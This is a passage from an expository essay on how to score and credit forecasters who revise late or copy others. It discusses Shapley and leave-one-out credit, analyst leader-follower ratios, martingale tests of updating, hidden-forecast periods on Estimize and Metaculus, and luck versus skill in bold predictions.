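Waiting can only shorten the time for which a report earns money, so people have a reason to report as soon as they know something. Racing to report first also gains them little. A courtsider two seconds ahead of the broadcast would be paid for only two seconds' worth of improvement, which wouldn't cover the ticket. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that honest, immediate reporting is an equilibrium in which people put in the amount of effort that is best for society. The organizer doesn't need to know how costly the search for information is, but does have to decide how the value of a forecast changes over time.

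The evidence for this market comes only from simulations, most of them with two participants. Traders in an ordinary market spent too much on getting information quickly when it was easy to find. They spent just as much when it would take so long to find that it would be useless, whereas participants in the new market didn't try to get it.

The proof also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally good and independent once the outcome is known, and that each additional dollar of effort brings a smaller improvement. Independence is the hardest to arrange, because forecasters read the same news and reports. If Ben's evidence in month six is just the committee minutes that Ana read in month one, the market will count them twice and show 90% when they support only 60%.

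## How can credit be shared by what each forecaster added?

Suppose Ana and Ben have both read the same committee minutes, and everyone knows it. Whichever of them reports first moves the group's forecast from 20% to 60%, and the other's report doesn't change it. If the answer is Yes, their reports have improved the group's log score by ln 3, or 1.099. How much of that improvement should be credited to each?

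Let $v(S)$ be the log score of the group's forecast when only the people in $S$ have contributed. One method adds people in the order they arrived and credits each with the resulting change in $v$. Ana then gets 1.099 and Ben gets nothing, as in Hanson's market.

The leave-one-out contribution compares the final group with the same group minus one person:

$$v(\text{everyone})-v(\text{everyone except } i)$$

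Without Ana, the group would still have Ben's 60%, and without Ben, it would still have Ana's. Each gets zero credit, although the group's forecast came entirely from them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a person's contribution over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ people could have arrived:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(\text{those before } i \text{, plus } i)-v(\text{those before } i)\bigr]$$

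Ana comes first in half the orders and Ben in the other half, so each gets 0.549.

The three measures also differ when people have different evidence. This table shows the credit each measure gives Ana and then Ben if Ana reports first. The last row covers the earlier question of whether two coins landed differently, which here resolves Yes.

| What they know | Order of arrival | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
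|---|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 1.099 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.549 each |
| Independent evidence of equal strength | 1.099 and 0.405 | 0.405 each | 0.752 each |
| One coin each | 0 and 0.693 | 0.693 each | 0.347 each |

Payments by order of arrival and by Shapley value always add up to the group's total improvement. Leave-one-out payments can add up to less than that, and in the coin example they add up to twice as much. In the same example, only the person who speaks second is paid under order of arrival.

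Only crediting by order of arrival accounts for who was early. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, so the actual order has no effect, and leave-one-out considers only the final group. An organizer can account for timing by calculating either measure month by month, as Schoenebeck and colleagues' market in effect does with leave-one-out. If Ben reports the shared evidence at the start of month six, Ana is alone for the first five months. Averaged over all ten months, the Shapley value gives her 0.824 and Ben 0.275. Leave-one-out gives Ben nothing and Ana 0.549, because she stops earning credit on the day he publishes.

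### Did Ben copy?

None of these measures distinguishes between Ben reading the minutes himself and copying Ana's number, though ideally the difference would matter a great deal. If he copied it, he and the group would still be at 20% without Ana. Measured against that outcome, all three measures would give Ana 1.099 and Ben nothing. But a grader who deletes Ana's forecast from the record leaves Ben's 60% in place and treats it as something the group would have had anyway, even if he copied it from her.

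A site could log what people looked at before forecasting. Estimize, a website where the public forecasts company earnings, kept such records. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found from them that seeing more of the public information made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. Even a complete log wouldn't show whether Ben copied Ana, since he could have seen her forecast and then checked the minutes himself. Hiding every forecast until everyone had reported would prevent copying, but the public would get no early warning.

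### Who improves a crowd's average?

To apply any of these measures to real forecasts, someone has to decide how the group's forecast is made. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, used the plain average of everyone's probabilities and a leave-one-out measure. They first turned the Brier score into a scale from 0 to 100, on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 75. If $S_t$ is the crowd's score on event $t$ and $S_t^{-j}$ is its score without judge $j$, then over $T$ events

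$$C_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(S_t-S_t^{-j}\bigr)$$

In their example, nine judges say 20% and a tenth says 70% about something that happens. The tenth judge raises the average from 20% to 25%, which raises the crowd's score from 36 to 43.75, a contribution of 7.75 points. A judge who agrees with an accurate crowd adds almost nothing. The measure therefore identifies people who were right when most others were wrong, which a plain accuracy score can obscure when many of the questions are easy.

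The data came from a volunteer forecasting site where 1,233 people had answered 104 questions about current events by January 2012. Budescu and Chen analysed the 420 who had answered at least ten. For each question, they calculated each person's contribution on the other questions, dropped anyone whose contribution wasn't positive, and weighted the rest by the size of their contributions.

| How they combined the forecasts | Average score |
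|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution, positive contributors only | 88.3 |
| Plain average of positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Plain average of all 420 | 83.7 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 77.4 |

Weighting forecasters by contribution closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect score. Most of the gain came from deciding whom to leave out. The gain seems to reflect real differences between forecasters, because it disappeared when Budescu and Chen replaced the forecasts with random ones that had the same mean and spread on each question.

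Budescu and Chen then tested the weights on 90 new questions, updating them as each question resolved. The weighted forecast beat the plain average on 71 of them. They put the improvement at 39%, though the average scores they report, 83.6 and 87.9, imply about 26% by their earlier formula. The weighted forecast did worse than the plain average on the 16 economic questions.

This is good evidence that past contribution helps to pick forecasters. It isn't evidence about earliness, because the analysis used only each person's last forecast, and 90% of judges never revised. In the running example, the last forecasts of Ana, Ben and Cal are 60%, 60% and 90%, which average 70%. Cal's contribution is +7 points, while Ana and Ben get −2.75 each because their forecasts lowered the average. In month three, with Ben and Cal still at 20%, Ana's contribution would have been almost +20.

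Averaging also rewards copying. Suppose eight people say 20%, Ana says 60%, and Ben copies her. His copy pulls the average further towards the right answer, so he gets 5.2 points, the same as Ana. He would get zero, as in the first table, only if the group recognized repeated evidence and ignored it.

Paying people by this measure would also give them a reason to exaggerate, though this didn't arise in the study because the volunteers weren't paid by it. The judge who believes 70% while nine others say 20% has only a tenth of the weight in the average, so an honest report leaves the crowd's forecast far below what she thinks is right. Given her belief, she would expect to contribute 4.75 points by reporting 70% and 7.4 by reporting 100%. In Hanson's market she has no reason to exaggerate, because her report replaces the group's forecast instead of being averaged into it.

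Sempere and Lawsen suggest that tournaments use collaborative scores, perhaps ones that approximate each person's Shapley value, so that forecasters gain by sharing what they know. One highly ranked Metaculus forecaster told them about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money. Sempere and Lawsen's simplest proposal adds a forecaster's own Brier score to the group's and subtracts the score of a starting forecast. Organizers would have to pay forecasters directly for this score, because people competing for shares of a fixed prize still lose by helping each other. This means organizers can't know the total cost in advance.

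If the group's forecast is an average that includes hers, the judge still has a small incentive to exaggerate under this score. When the score's two parts have equal weight, she does best by reporting about 74%. Leaving her forecast out of the group's half would remove that incentive, and she could then gain from that half only by improving the others' forecasts.

### Does it count if others follow?

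Stock analysts forecast the same companies' earnings again and again, so their record makes it possible to ask who moves first. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, ranked analysts by whether others revised their forecasts soon after they did. Wang (2006), in *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts*, a master's project at McMaster University, sets out the formula. For each forecast an analyst issues, take the $N$ forecasts by other analysts just before it and the $N$ just after it. If the earlier ones came $a_1,\dots,a_N$ days before hers and the later ones $b_1,\dots,b_N$ days after, the leader-follower ratio is

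$$\text{LFR}=\frac{a_1+\dots+a_N}{b_1+\dots+b_N}$$

A leader forecasts after a quiet period and others soon follow, so her ratio is above 1. In Wang's example, the five forecasts before the leader's came 12, 10, 8, 7 and 5 days earlier, and the next five came 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days later. The ratio is 42/20, or 2.1. (Wang gives the first sum as 52 and the ratio as 2.6.) One such episode is weak evidence, because under the formula's statistical assumptions an analyst who had no effect on anyone would get a ratio above 2.3 about one time in ten.

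Cooper and colleagues found that leaders' forecasts moved share prices more than followers' did. They also found that ranking analysts by timeliness was more informative than ranking them by accuracy or by the unusual trading that followed their forecasts. This makes sense because an analyst can become accurate by waiting to see other analysts' forecasts, but waiting makes it harder to become a leader.

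However, the ratio doesn't use actual earnings, so an analyst whom others follow into a mistake still scores highly. Wang studied technology companies from 1994 to 2003 and ranked each analyst's accuracy on a company from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Six months before the end of the financial year, leaders averaged 0.486 and followers 0.512. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it had mostly disappeared three months later.

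Leadership may not be a very stable trait either. Wang found that about 32% of analysts led on at least one company in a given year, and 11% did so two years in a row. If leaders were chosen at random each year, 10% would lead two years in a row. This may be partly because Wang's method picks a fixed number of leaders for each company, even when there is little evidence that anyone is leading.

The flurry may also come from analysts reacting to the same news. If a company issues bad news on Monday, and the quickest analyst revises on Tuesday and the rest by Friday, the quickest looks like a leader even though the others weren't following her. Wang dropped forecasts made within five days of an earnings announcement, which removes the most obvious cases. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, went further. They collected 247,032 sequences in which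 one analyst makes a forecast, a second makes a different one, and the first then revises. If the first forecasts $1.00 a share, the second forecasts $1.10, and the first moves to $1.03, she has closed 30% of the gap.

Some of that movement comes from news that reached both analysts, but less news can arrive between the first two forecasts when they are closer together. Cohn and Juergens therefore estimated how much of the gap an analyst would close if no time passed between those two forecasts. They got between 21% and 36%, at least three-quarters of the average movement. The method assumes that news doesn't bunch up in the short intervals between forecasts, which seems reasonable. The estimates are also highest for 1992 to 2000, when analysts could see each other's forecasts quickly and some still had privileged access to companies.

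So analysts do influence each other, and employers seem to value that influence. Among equally accurate analysts, the more influential were more likely to be named as stars by *Institutional Investor* magazine, to move to a more prestigious firm and to stay in the profession. Analysts visibly influence investors less often. Loh and Stulz (2011), in *When Are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, found that only 12% of changes in analysts' recommendations noticeably moved the share price, though changes by leaders were more likely to do so.

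A worse flaw for long-range forecasts is that the ratio rewards people who are only a few days ahead of the others. Ana was five months ahead of Ben and eight ahead of Cal, so a long gap followed her forecast, and the formula counts that gap as a sign that nobody thought the forecast worth a response. Paying people by the ratio would also encourage them to publish just before scheduled news, when everybody is about to revise.

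### A fund that pays for originality

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, pays outsiders partly for what their forecasts add. It gives them disguised data about thousands of shares, and they send back predictions of which will do best over roughly the next month. They stake the fund's own cryptocurrency on their predictions, earning more of it if they score well and losing some if they score badly. The fund weights the predictions by stake, combines them into a single forecast and trades on it.

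Part of an entrant's score measures plain accuracy. The other part, which Numerai calls Meta Model Contribution, removes whatever the prediction has in common with the combined forecast and measures how well the remainder predicts returns. In simplified form, with $r$ for a correlation, it is

$$r(\text{entrant, returns})-r(\text{entrant, combined})\times r(\text{combined, returns})$$

Suppose the combined forecast has a correlation of 0.03 with returns, which is small but useful across thousands of shares. One entrant's predictions have a correlation of 0.025 with returns and 0.9 with the combined forecast, so her contribution is 0.025 − (0.9 × 0.03), or −0.002. A second entrant's predictions have a correlation of only 0.020 with returns but 0.5 with the combined forecast, so the second contribution is 0.020 − (0.5 × 0.03), or +0.005. The second entrant is less accurate but adds more because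 the fund already has most of the first entrant's information.

This is close to a leave-one-out measure. It gives the rate at which the combined forecast would improve if the fund put slightly more weight on that entrant. Because payment is proportional to stake, an entrant gains nothing by splitting her stake between two accounts. If other people find the same pattern and stake money on it, the pattern gets more weight in the combined forecast, and everyone who uses it earns less, including the person who first found it.

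Everyone in a round faces the same deadline, so the formula has no term for being early. But an entrant who finds a pattern a year before the others collects a year of payments at the higher rate. A long series of short forecasts, unlike a single question about 2040, can therefore reward early discovery without anyone recording who was first.

### What copies do to the original's share

The copying problem is even clearer in markets for data, because a data set can be duplicated for free. If a market pays sellers by Shapley value and nine strangers resell Ana's evidence, her payment falls from 1.099 to 0.110. Ana can also gain by copying her own evidence. If she and Ben both sell the same evidence and she opens a second account, the 1.099 is split three ways instead of two. Her total payment rises from 0.549 to 0.732, and Ben's falls from 0.549 to 0.366.

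Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, propose shrinking each seller's Shapley value according to how similar their data are to everyone else's:

$$\text{payment}_i=\phi_i\times\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\text{similarity}(i,j)\Bigr)$$

The market chooses $\lambda$, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is ln 2, each exact copy in the market halves the payment to everyone who holds the same data. Ana and Ben would each get 0.275 at first. If Ana opened a second account, her two accounts together would get only 0.183, so she would have no reason to open it.

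With this repair, payments no longer add up to what the data were worth, and honest sellers are paid less when other people copy data. When Ana opens her second account, Ben's payment falls from 0.275 to 0.092 although he has done nothing. If one person stole Ana's data and sold it too, her payment would fall from 1.099 to 0.275, half of what she would get under the plain Shapley value. A rival could cut her payment to almost nothing by uploading her data a few times.

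Another possible fix is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages a person's contribution over every group the others could form, giving each group equal weight. Ana and Ben would get 0.549 each. If Ana used two accounts, each would get 0.275, leaving her total unchanged, and with three accounts her total would fall. But this method also reduces everyone's credit when somebody copies a forecast, and if nine people copied Ana's, she would get only 0.002.

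Both repairs stop Ana from copying herself, but they don't stop others from copying her. Giving credit by order of arrival deals with both problems, because any copy that comes after the original gets no credit. This only requires a trustworthy record of dates, but it also credits someone who steals a forecast and publishes it first.

### Credit for the first discoverer

Science has long assigned credit strictly by order of arrival. Under what sociologists call the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and someone who makes it independently a month later gets almost none. This looks unfair if credit is supposed to reward skill or effort, since the second person may have shown just as much of both.

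Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way of sending researchers where they will do the most good. Society gains a lot from the first discovery of a vaccine or a theorem and very little from the second. For example, two independent lines of research towards the same result might have a 60% and a 30% chance of success, and a new researcher might be able to add 10 percentage points to the stronger line's chance or 12 to the weaker line's. If every success earned a reward, she would join the weaker line. But success there is useful only if the stronger line fails, so joining it would add 12 × 0.4, or 4.8 points, to the chance that anyone makes the discovery, while joining the stronger line would add 10 × 0.7, or 7 points. The priority rule gives her a reason to join the stronger line because it rewards only the first discovery.

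On this view, Ben deserves nothing for reaching 60% in month six, even if he worked it all out alone.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, replies that this defence assumes the first finding can be trusted. If many published findings are wrong, a second team that gets the same result has added important evidence, and a rule that gives it no credit discourages people from checking. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did.

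Romero's reply is at least as strong for forecasts, since a single forecast of 60% from someone who says she has read the minutes is much easier to get wrong than a laboratory result. Hanson's rule can give credit for checking, which the priority rule can't. If the group only half trusts Ana, it might stop at 40% after her report and go to 60% once Ben has read the minutes and agrees. She would then earn 0.693, and he would earn 0.405 for confirming her finding. But he would earn the same 0.405 if he had copied her number and the group had mistaken that for a check.

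## How should someone who moved later be judged?

Ben's move from 20% to 60% in month six could have happened in at least three ways. The committee might have published its minutes that week, in which case Ben responded at once to new information. The minutes might have been public since the first day, and Ben overlooked or dismissed them for five months. Or he might have copied Ana's number without ever opening the minutes.

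Most people would judge Ben differently in each case, but his time-averaged log score is −1.060 in all of them. That seems harsh if there was nothing to read until month six, because 20% would have been the right forecast for the first five months. But over many such questions, he would outscore someone who spent those months at 60%. When the right probability is 20%, four questions in five resolve No, and five months at 20% add on average 0.167 more to a forecaster's score than five months at 60%. On a single question that resolves Yes, a reader can't tell from the score whether Ben was unlucky or inattentive.

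### The delay has already cost him

Ben's five months at 20% have already put him 0.549 behind Ana, so taking more off his score for changing his mind would count the same error twice.

Penalizing revisions would also give Ben a reason not to correct the error. When he comes to believe 60% in month six, moving his forecast there raises his expected score for the whole question by 0.191. If the organizer deducts more than that for a revision, his expected score is higher if he stays at 20%, and for another five months the public sees a forecast he no longer believes. A penalty that grows with the size of the revision leads him to move only part of the way. If the penalty is 0.05 for every ten percentage points, his best report is 37%.

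Ridicule can also discourage people from revising their forecasts. A commentator who expects to be called a flip-flopper has a reason to defend an old number, or to change it so slowly that nobody notices. By contrast, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) cites Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's remark that people who are right a lot often change their minds.

A fair judge would ask when the reason for the change became available. Forecasters can make this easier to check by writing down in advance what would change their forecasts. If Ben had noted in month one that the committee's backing for the bill would move him to 60%, and he moved on the day the committee backed it, it would be unreasonable to call him slow.

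The same question applies to people who never move. Ana stayed at 60% when something led Cal to raise his forecast to 90% in month nine. If it was public, her good start doesn't excuse ignoring it for two months, which made her score 0.081 worse than if she had joined him.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Ignoring evidence can leave a pattern in a forecaster's revisions. A rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value:

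$$E[\,p_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at time } t\,]=p_t$$

Suppose Ben's forecast is 20% and he knows that the committee's chair will give an interview next week. He thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the interview will raise his forecast to 50%, and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 10%. The average of his possible forecasts next week is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%, so he is right to say 20% now. If he thought the chance of a rise was five in eight, the average would be 35%, and he should say 35% today because he already has the information that justifies it.

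A forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In the earlier volcano example, the forecaster starts at 20%. There is a 98% chance that the first month is quiet and she lowers her forecast to 18.4%, and a 2% chance that the volcano erupts and she raises it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 20%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a similar example of a politician who will win an election only if he avoids a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of making one in each of the last three weeks, a rational forecast starts at 12.5%, doubles after each week without a gaffe, and falls to zero if he makes one. A long, steady rise or fall therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is slow to update.

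Regnier calls a forecasting system efficient if nobody could improve its latest forecast by looking only at its earlier ones. Revisions in such a system tend neither to continue in the same direction nor to reverse. Many people find this odd, because a smooth series looks more competent than a jumpy one. Regnier quotes the economist William Nordhaus's explanation that efficient forecasts "appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly".

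A time-averaged score can miss this kind of inefficiency. Regnier compares two systems that each make an early and a late forecast of the same events. On the halved Brier score, both get 0.240 for their early forecasts and 0.160 for their late ones. When the early forecast is 60%, late forecasts average 60% in the efficient system but 44% in the other, so anyone who knew the pattern could predict a fall. The inefficient system's late forecasts also leave out useful information from the early ones. When an early 60% has dropped to 20%, the event still happens one time in three. Combining both forecasts would improve the late score to 0.149. But any score that grades each moment separately and then adds up the results rates the two systems as equal.

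Regnier later developed tests for predictable revisions in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* (2018) and applied them to the US National Hurricane Center's wind forecasts and to statistical forecasts of elections. The tests found evidence that both could be improved using the predictors they already included. Neither the hurricane forecasters nor the election modellers were resisting evidence to save face, so predictable revisions can come from a flawed method as well as from stubbornness.

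### How much should a forecast move?

Augenblick and Rabin turn the martingale property into a test that needs no view about what the right forecast was. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. When a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so over its whole life

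$$E\Bigl[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Bigr]=p_0(1-p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the first forecast and the sum includes the final jump to 0% or 100%.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, give a short proof that the expected squares of a martingale's revisions add up to $p_0(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the first forecast. The outcome, counted as 1 or 0, differs from the first forecast by the sum of all the revisions. The revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so the expected square of their sum is the sum of their expected squares. The expected square of their sum is also the variance of a yes-or-no event, which is $p_0(1-p_0)$.

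The game in which two coins must both land heads illustrates the result. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16 either way. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

In the running example, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% should expect a total movement of 0.16. The table compares that with the actual movement. It also includes the market in which Ana and Cal traded, and a forecaster who stays at 20% until the answer is known.

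| Forecaster | Path | Expected movement | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60%, 100% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 20%, 60%, 100% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Cal | 20%, 90%, 100% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Market | 20%, 60%, 90%, 100% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Never revises | 20%, 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

None of these paths proves anything. The event was unlikely on the evidence available at the start, so forecasts that began at 20% had to move a long way. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% can have up to a 5% chance of moving more than 2.18 in total. To pass that limit, Ben would have had to swing between 20% and 60% fourteen times. There is no lower limit on movement. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% one point at a time moves only 0.005, and the example of the politician who might make a gaffe shows how that could be rational.

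The total movement of actual forecasts can also be well above or below the expected figure. The daily forecasts for Hurricane Sandy moved 0.21, from a starting uncertainty of 0.12. Regnier also gives six of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for a Republican majority in the US Senate in 2012. They began at 42.5% in July, rose to 55%, and fell to 4.7% on election day. Including the final drop to zero, they moved 0.12, from a starting uncertainty of 0.24. Each total comes from a single event, so neither shows that the forecasters reacted too much or too little.

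The test becomes useful over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Random entry errors are unlikely to explain this excess, because they would have to be implausibly large, about 13 points when the true belief was 50%. Individuals' excess movement was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year among people who made more forecasts than average.

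The typical fault in this group was moving too much, the opposite of what people usually suspect of someone like Ben. For a single revision, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$, which is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50%. Excess movement therefore means that people became confident and then predictably lost some of that confidence, perhaps because they overreacted to news or forgot what they knew before. Sports betting markets did better. On the exchange Betfair, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

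A late mover can pass the test by starting at the right probability and then ignoring all news until the answer arrives. On questions like Ben's, she moves 0.64 when the answer is Yes and 0.04 when it is No, which averages 0.16. A grader can detect this only by comparing her with people who followed the news, as a Peer score does.

Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the crowd's forecast tended to fall back slightly the day after a rise. If the crowd updated too slowly, as users have often suspected, a rise would tend to be followed by another. The reversal looks like noise from individual forecasters, especially as it was clearest on questions with few of them. The busiest questions may have had a little momentum, with a correlation of very roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next. Momentum doesn't necessarily mean that individuals are slow to react to news. If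 people log in on different days and each updates fully when they do, the crowd's median will still drift for a while.

The movement test weakly supports the same conclusion. The crowd's forecasts on about 5,300 Metaculus questions moved about 25% more than uncertainty fell in the second half of each question's life. But some of these questions were about quantities, such as dates and prices, and Augenblick and Rabin show that the test doesn't work on forecasts of a quantity's expected value unless the forecasters also report how uncertain they are.

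### Which updating habits go with accuracy?

Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from four seasons of a US intelligence forecasting tournament, held from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters worked alone, couldn't see anyone else's numbers, and could revise whenever they liked. The researchers compared accuracy within each question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones, and included only people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

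They measured how often forecasters revised their estimates, how far they moved them, and how often they re-entered the number they already had. In their example, a forecaster puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date at 25%, confirms it, raises it to 45% and then cuts it to 9%. Her revisions are 20 and 36 points, an average of 28, and one of her four entries is a confirmation.

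The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first judgement or to make a few large changes. The frequency and size of revisions seem to reflect different strengths. People who revised often looked at more information and improved as a question went on. Those who made small revisions were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct.

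This fits the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in an overlapping set of forecasts. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, so large changes count for much more. A single 40-point revision adds 0.16 to a forecaster's total, whereas four 10-point revisions in the same direction add 0.04. A forecaster can therefore revise very often without moving too much.

Some evidence also suggests that good habits can be taught. In an experiment described in Scientific American, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training. The trained group then revised more often and by smaller amounts, and was more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* attributes part of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. But the training could also have improved people's first forecasts, leaving them less to revise, so the experiment doesn't show that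 smaller revisions made them more accurate.

Ben made one 40-point revision in ten months. If he did the same on dozens of questions, that would be a reason to doubt his skill. We can infer very little from one question, because there may have been only one piece of news, and it may have justified a 40-point change.

Forecasters also shouldn't be rewarded for making small revisions. Suppose Ben believes 60% in month six but, to look judicious, raises his forecast by eight points a month and reaches 60% only in month ten. His path now looks more like a skilled forecaster's, but his time-averaged score falls from −1.060 to −1.233, and for four months he publishes numbers he knows are too low. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict his next revision. Small revisions are a sign of skill when they respond to small pieces of news, but not when the forecaster is spreading out his response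 to one large piece.

### When the late mover copied

If Ben copied Ana, his forecast improved, and a reader who consulted only him was better off. But copying can harm the group. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a 2015 test of this effect, which researchers ran with the earnings-forecasting site Estimize. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people until they had entered their own. These "blind" users could still see what Wall Street analysts expected. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see everything.

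People who could see other users' forecasts were slightly more accurate individually. But when the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the average from the blind group, who couldn't see others' forecasts, was closer to the company's actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. If the two groups were equal, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in 40. In a pilot with 13 companies, the researchers let the blind users see the other forecasts and then revise their own. The average of their original forecasts beat the average of their revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once.

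It may seem strange that better individual forecasts can make a worse average. The explanation is an identity that holds for any set of numerical forecasts:

$$\text{squared error of the average}=\text{average squared error}-\text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Suppose a company will earn 10 cents a share. One person forecasts 6 cents, and another, working alone, would forecast 14. Both are off by 4, but their average is exactly right. If the second person sees the 6 and lowers her forecast to 9, she is off by only 1, but the average becomes 7.5, which is off by 2.5. The consensus now reflects less of her own research, and her forecast no longer offsets the first person's error.

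The example also shows that copying does the most damage when the copier has evidence of their own. If Ben has none, copying Ana's 60% hides nothing, though it may give her view too much weight. If he has read something that points to 90% but moves his forecast towards Ana's because she seems confident, the group loses information that only he could have supplied. On Estimize, people relied more on others' forecasts when those came from influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else.

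In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Before the experiments, its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time. Over the year after the change, it did so 64.1% of the time for the same companies. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so the randomized comparison is better evidence, but both suggest that hiding forecasts improved the consensus.

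Metaculus worried about copying because it could divert prize money. It calculated that a simple program copying the crowd's median would have come first in one of its tournaments and won about 15% of the prize money (Metaculus, 2022). If the program's owner had shared it with ten friends, their copies would almost certainly have taken most of the pool while contributing nothing.

In November 2021 the site therefore introduced a hidden period at the start of each tournament question, when nobody can see the median. At the time, a forecaster's prize also depended on coverage, which the tournaments counted only during the hidden period. A program that waited for the median to appear got no coverage and so no money. A program could still enter 50% on every question at the start and switch to the median later. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30%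 of the time each question was open would have put the second kind of program in the bottom half of the rankings, with very little prize money.

In the running example, suppose the site hides all forecasts for the first two months and Ben copies Ana as soon as they appear. His forecast stays at 20% for a fifth of the question's duration, so Ana finishes 0.220 ahead. If he could have copied her on the first day, they would have tied.

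The drawback is that the public can't see Ana's forecast for those two months either. Metaculus says it could hide the median throughout if rewarding accuracy were its only goal. A short hidden period suits a question on which early warning matters, while Estimize can be stricter because a company's earnings come out within weeks. Neither arrangement helps a judge work out why Ben moved in month six, long after Ana's number became visible. To learn that, the judge would need Ben to enter his own estimate before looking at hers, as the blind users did, and then record how far he moved after seeing it.

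## How often is a correct early call luck?

Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold early call, each about a different event. Twenty of them are skilled and have a 20% chance of being right. The other 980 have a 5% chance. On average, four skilled forecasters and 49 unskilled ones will be right, so a forecaster picked at random from those 53 has about a 7.5% chance of being skilled.

A skilled forecaster's bold call is four times as likely to come true as an unskilled forecaster's, so each success multiplies the odds that the forecaster is skilled by four. Those odds start at 1 to 49 and reach 16 to 49 after two independent successes, which is about a 25% chance of skill. A third would raise the chance to 57%.

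Each failure multiplies the odds of skill by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so about eight failures cancel one success. The economist Steven Levitt told the Freakonomics podcast that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in the last 15. She talked a lot about the two successes, and he had to remind her of the 13 failures. With the numbers above, that record raises the chance of skill from 2% to only 3.4%.

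The answer also depends heavily on how common skill is. If 20% of forecasters were skilled, a single success would raise the chance of skill to 50%. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) notes growing evidence that skill is a stable trait and that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, but this doesn't tell us how many people can foresee rare events. If only 2% of forecasters are skilled, a skilled forecaster would typically need about 28 bold calls before her record raised the chance that she was skilled to 50%. Few people make that many independent bold calls about the distant future, and even fewer live long enough to see them all resolve.

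### Why the boldest winners can be the worst forecasters

So far each forecaster has made one call, but reckless forecasters usually make more. If each unskilled forecaster makes five bold calls and each skilled forecaster makes one, 23% of the unskilled will have at least one success, compared with 20% of the skilled, so having a success is slight evidence against skill.

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) reached a similar conclusion using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. According to Freakonomics, they examined seven consecutive half-yearly surveys, in which about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment. Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

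*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), a Harvard Business Review interview, describes an analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. The analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. Denrell also mentions Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn said he got the idea from visiting a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

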